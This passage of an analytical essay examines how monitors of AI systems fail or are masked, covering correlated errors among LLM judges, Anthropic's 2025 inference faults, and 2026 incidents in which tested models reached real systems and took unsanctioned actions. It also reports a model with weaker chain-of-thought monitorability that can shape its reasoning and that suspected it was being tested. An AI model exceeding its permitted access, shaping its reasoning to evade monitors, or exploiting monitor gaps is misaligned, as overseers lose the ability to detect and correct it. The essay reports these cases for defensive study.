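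(0.3 × 0.95) + (0.7 × 0.45) = 0.60

The monitor now misses four times as many bad sessions, although nothing in it has broken. Fifty probes in the old proportions would still give a score of about 0.9. A single flag is therefore less useful for a monitor than for a gauge, because the monitor can work well for one kind of session and be nearly useless for another. Separate probe results for each kind would at least show which kind the monitor handles badly, but not that this kind had become more common.

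The true value is also hard to find out. Someone who distrusts a tank gauge can measure the level by hand, but an AI system often has no quick equivalent. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable labelled data as a barrier to monitoring, because correct labels may be late, costly or unavailable. They also report that human reviewers may not be able to keep up. In the worked example, reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions a day would find 0.3 bad ones on average if B were working properly and about 0.6 if B were missing its records. After a week they would have found about two or about four, far too few to tell the two cases apart.

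Both the monitored system and its monitor can change overnight. Replacing a valve leaves a work order, but the supplier of a hosted AI model may update it without telling the customer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies measurement failures in AI systems, puts the time needed to detect such a change at between a day and several weeks. Monitoring that counts errors will not reveal the change, since the new model still answers every request. The customer has to compare the new answers with earlier ones, for example by length or meaning.

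An update to the monitor can look like a change in the monitored system. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model as a "judge" to find irrelevant results in search and recommendations. Its designers worried that the supplier might silently replace the judge. They had found that changing the wording of the judge's instructions or the format of its answers could noticeably reduce its accuracy, and that the effect differed between models. They therefore record the judge's identity, average scores and alert rate on every run, and compare the scores and alert rate with baselines from two periods. The comparison matters more than the recorded name because the name might stay the same when the model changes. But a sudden fall in the scores could come from either the judge or the search results. Having the judge rescore a fixed set of old results would show whether the judge had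 changed.

Finally, two monitors may share their errors. The 97 percent figure depends on their errors being independent, and there is now good evidence that the errors of similar AI models often aren't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

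Correlation is a convenient way to measure this, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. For two monitors with recalls of 0.9 and 0.7, a correlation of ρ gives:

chance that both miss = 0.03 + ρ × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.03 + 0.137ρ

| Pair of judges in the experiment | Average correlation of errors | Share of bad sessions caught at that correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (for comparison) | 0 | 97% |
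| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 96% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 91% |

An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone. The last column is only a rough guide, because comparing two responses is a different task from catching bad sessions. If it is roughly right, adding a second monitor built on a similar model raises the share of bad sessions caught from 90% to only about 91%, so the company has much less of a backup than it thinks.

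Buying from a different supplier may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same design, shared more of their errors, but Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference between judges from one company and judges from several. Both found that more accurate models shared more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of a different kind of AI judge. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training, a common tendency to read instructions literally, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

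This matters most when a monitor is out of service and engineers need a substitute. Another leading model is the natural choice because it is accurate and quick to set up, but it is likely to miss many of the same sessions as the original. If the engineers check the substitute against the original's earlier verdicts, the close agreement will look reassuring, as matching readings would have at Waterford. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to reveal shared mistakes, and used 100 in some of their tests. A company could prepare such a set in advance and test every substitute on it on the first day of an outage.

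## What AI incidents and developers' reports show

Test cases with trusted answers help only if they are sensitive enough to reveal the fault. In August 2025, users began to complain that some answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not detect the problem. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

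| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, reaching every platform by 18 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, and errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
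| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous one, so some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

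An evaluation can easily miss a fault of this size. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, and Claude normally gets 90 percent right but only 70 percent right on the wrong server. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the score falls by 0.16 percentage points, well within the variation expected from chance (a standard deviation of about 0.95 points). With 16 percent misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, which is hard to miss. Such an evaluation would have been useless for detecting the fault in the first three weeks. It would probably have caught it on 31 August, but only if its questions took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

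The overlap between the faults slowed the diagnosis. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change. The other two faults were already several days old, so the increase had at least three possible explanations. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

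This was not strictly a masked second failure, because Anthropic apparently had not found the routing fault when the others began, so there was no out-of-service flag that engineers could have blamed for the later symptoms. The postmortem is good evidence that overlapping faults are hard to separate, but it doesn't show how much sooner engineers would have found any one of them alone.

For at least three days, the public record also showed a fault as fixed while it was probably still degrading another model. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a notice that listed two issues as resolved by 9 September, one of them affecting some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, after noticing user reports that fitted the compiler fault, Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025) that this issue also affected Opus 3. A list of the models that engineers had tested after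 the fix would have made the gap in the record easier to see.

### A workaround that hid a deeper fault

The compiler fault has a longer history and is the clearest case of masking here. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude, when running on Google's TPU chips at "temperature zero", sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). At that setting, the model should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround.

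They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so two steps could produce different results for which token was most probable. On 26 August 2025, they deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

Removing the workaround exposed another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic acknowledged that the workaround had been "inadvertently masking" the problem. It had done so for about eight months.

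Anthropic documents a clear case of masking, in which the response to a known fault removed the sign of another. But both faults were in the program that generates answers, not in a monitor. The approximate method may have been faulty before December 2024, in which case the hidden fault was the older of the two.

The workaround also seems to have protected users while it hid the fault, much as version 03 of the Boeing 777's software did. Removing a workaround therefore deserves the same care as returning an instrument to service. Engineers could run the new code without it and compare the chosen tokens with those from a slower, exact method. They would have to try many configurations, because this fault came and went depending on the surrounding operations and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method after finding that it no longer slowed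 the system down much.

### Cyber tests with a safeguard switched off

Developers and government institutes test whether AI models can break into computer systems. They often switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model this way, because the filters would hide what it can do. With that safeguard out of service, the testers depend on whatever barriers remain.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described unsanctioned actions that models took during its tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported a milder case at OpenAI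 in September.

| Activity | Safeguard deliberately off | Barrier that people relied on | What revealed the failure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Misuse classifiers and the usual monitoring | Isolation from the internet | A review of old transcripts | At least 12 weeks for the earliest incident |
| AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July 2026 | Developers' cyber classifiers | The models' keeping to their task | General security monitoring | Up to three days |
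| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | None mentioned | Isolation from the internet | A monitor watching the run | Within 15 minutes |

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, and neither company knew. The review began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

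The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. In five of the six, the model eventually concluded that the system it had reached was real, so the transcripts contained evidence of the problem. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed it, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Checking whether each test machine could reach an outside address would have exposed the open connection before any model used it. Anthropic named better checks of internet access and real-time monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have helped.

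This incident comes close to a documented masked second failure. The usual safeguards were off and the isolation was missing. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what the models did, and a blocked attempt would probably have led someone to discover the open connection. But Anthropic does not establish that the isolation failed after the safeguards were turned off. It may have been missing from the start, which would make it a masked fault but not a second one.

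AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so it relied on the models to stay within their task. It had not specifically told them to, because this seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the barrier between the test machines and its other systems held.

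On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour. The monitoring that detected this was not designed to watch the tests. People outside AISI also stopped some of the most serious attempts, and AISI admitted that the margin was narrow in several cases. Spot checks would have worked much better here than at Anthropic, because a random sample of ten of the 122 transcripts would have had about a 59 percent chance of including a bad run.

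AISI's account documents only conditions that could allow masking. The cyber classifiers were off, but AISI doesn't claim they would have raised an alarm, and a purpose-built monitor did not yet exist. A mistake in the test instructions is a more interesting candidate for masking. In some runs, it led the model to believe the task had no permitted solution. Impossible tasks and very hard ones both produce failed runs, so anyone looking only at the success rate could easily have blamed the failures on difficulty. AISI is now adding checks that each task is solvable.

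AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it conceded that it had not revisited this judgment quickly enough. An expiry date on the permission, like the time limit on a shelved alarm, would have forced someone to review it.

In OpenAI's September case, a second barrier detected the failure of the first, so the failure was not masked. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

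OpenAI also replayed the records of its July incident, in which models left a test environment and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left the environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what it needed to catch.

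### A model whose reasoning is harder to monitor

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that such monitoring worked less well than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor is therefore still running but known to be degraded, like a gauge with a warning label. A further decline could be hard to distinguish from the one OpenAI has already announced.

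The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes measurements in which Astra performs a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. OpenAI checks the answers against known labels. The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that gets 90 percent of each kind of case right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

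| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths |

Repeating these tests on each new version is a form of known-answer probe, and it should reveal any further decline in the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of misbehaviour the tests cover. But some tests need the model to misbehave, and OpenAI leaves out a result if there are fewer than three positive cases. If a model rarely misbehaves, testers have few cases to measure the monitor with, so a decline in the monitor can be harder to notice.

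Most of Astra's decline comes from shorter reasoning, which is sometimes almost empty. The share of very short reasoning traces would be an easy warning sign to track, because counting them requires no labeled cases. It would miss reasoning that is long but misleading. For that, OpenAI has a separate test of whether a model can control its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. On traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra did this 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this ability as an early warning, since a model that can shape its reasoning might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI is still investigating why the figure rose.

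The monitor's alert count is a poor guide to whether Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past programming tasks in a simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. If that share was only 47 percent as large as the share it caught for Sol (34 ÷ 73), the counts would look the same even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol.

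OpenAI reports nothing that suggests such a large drop for this kind of misbehaviour. Many serious violations, such as deleting someone's data without permission, are visible in the model's actions, and Astra's scores for action-only monitoring had risen. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real. But Astra often wrote that it thought it was being tested, and Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence of how it would behave otherwise. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

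OpenAI has documented a degraded monitor, but not a second fault hidden by that degradation. A training mistake could be such a fault. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's account of accidentally letting automated graders see the reasoning of some recent models during training. A model that earns better marks for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it does. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that the accident had not damaged monitorability. If a similar mistake did damage it now, people might attribute the lower scores to the existing downward trend.

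Other checks OpenAI names include monitoring a model's internal activity directly and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. OpenAI also wants ways to audit a model that don't depend on its reasoning. But Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

OpenAI has promised not to accept further degradation in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for that limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra is to it. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described checking monitorability during training and before deployment. The checks during training are especially useful here because they can link a sudden drop to a particular change.

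### When the monitor itself is down

OpenAI set out its monitoring rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026. Before the July incident, it had not monitored every training run that used tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring of any use with tools.

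Alerts are meant to go out within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A real violation could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects it.

The August rules don't cover a monitor that has stopped working, which sends no alerts and so never starts the 30-minute period. The Salem nuclear plant had the same gap in 1992, when its operators started counting only when they discovered the loss. The later stages of OpenAI's design also depend on classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token, so a failure there would silence all of those stages.

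According to the system card, OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that lacked the required safeguards, including monitoring, until it complied. This is the closest thing to an outage rule, and in an outage it would mean failing closed, with work stopped until monitoring was restored. But OpenAI was describing the introduction of new safeguards, so we can only infer that the same rule applies when an existing safeguard breaks.

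For customers, the monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause a conversation after detecting a serious problem, but harm may occur first. For some requests through OpenAI's API, it can raise an alert but can't connect separate requests into one history or pause the conversation. If a customer has also arranged for OpenAI to keep no data, OpenAI presumably couldn't use a repaired monitor to check the sessions it had missed.

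In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its long-term goal is a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case that relies on a monitor no longer holds while the monitor is down. The case could set a time limit for the outage and require substitute checks, as a reactor's technical specifications do.

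OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work when they thought their safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Anthropic temporarily halted some of its training after its own incidents and tightened its security, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). A model's behaviour prompted both pauses, so neither is evidence that a company would stop work because a monitor had stopped reporting.

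Legal duties may also depend on where a model is running. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "general-purpose models with systemic risk", a category in the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to models it has released, and sometimes to internal use where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The failures at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI all happened during testing or training, so a process aimed mainly at released models could miss similar ones.

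OpenAI's November account describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or raise an alert. OpenAI depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. If the monitor then fails unnoticed, OpenAI is left relying mostly on isolation, which it tests continuously by having its strongest models try to get past it. Sending test inputs with known answers through the monitor just as often, and pausing the run when an expected alert doesn't arrive, would limit how long training could continue after an outage, even if nobody had noticed it.
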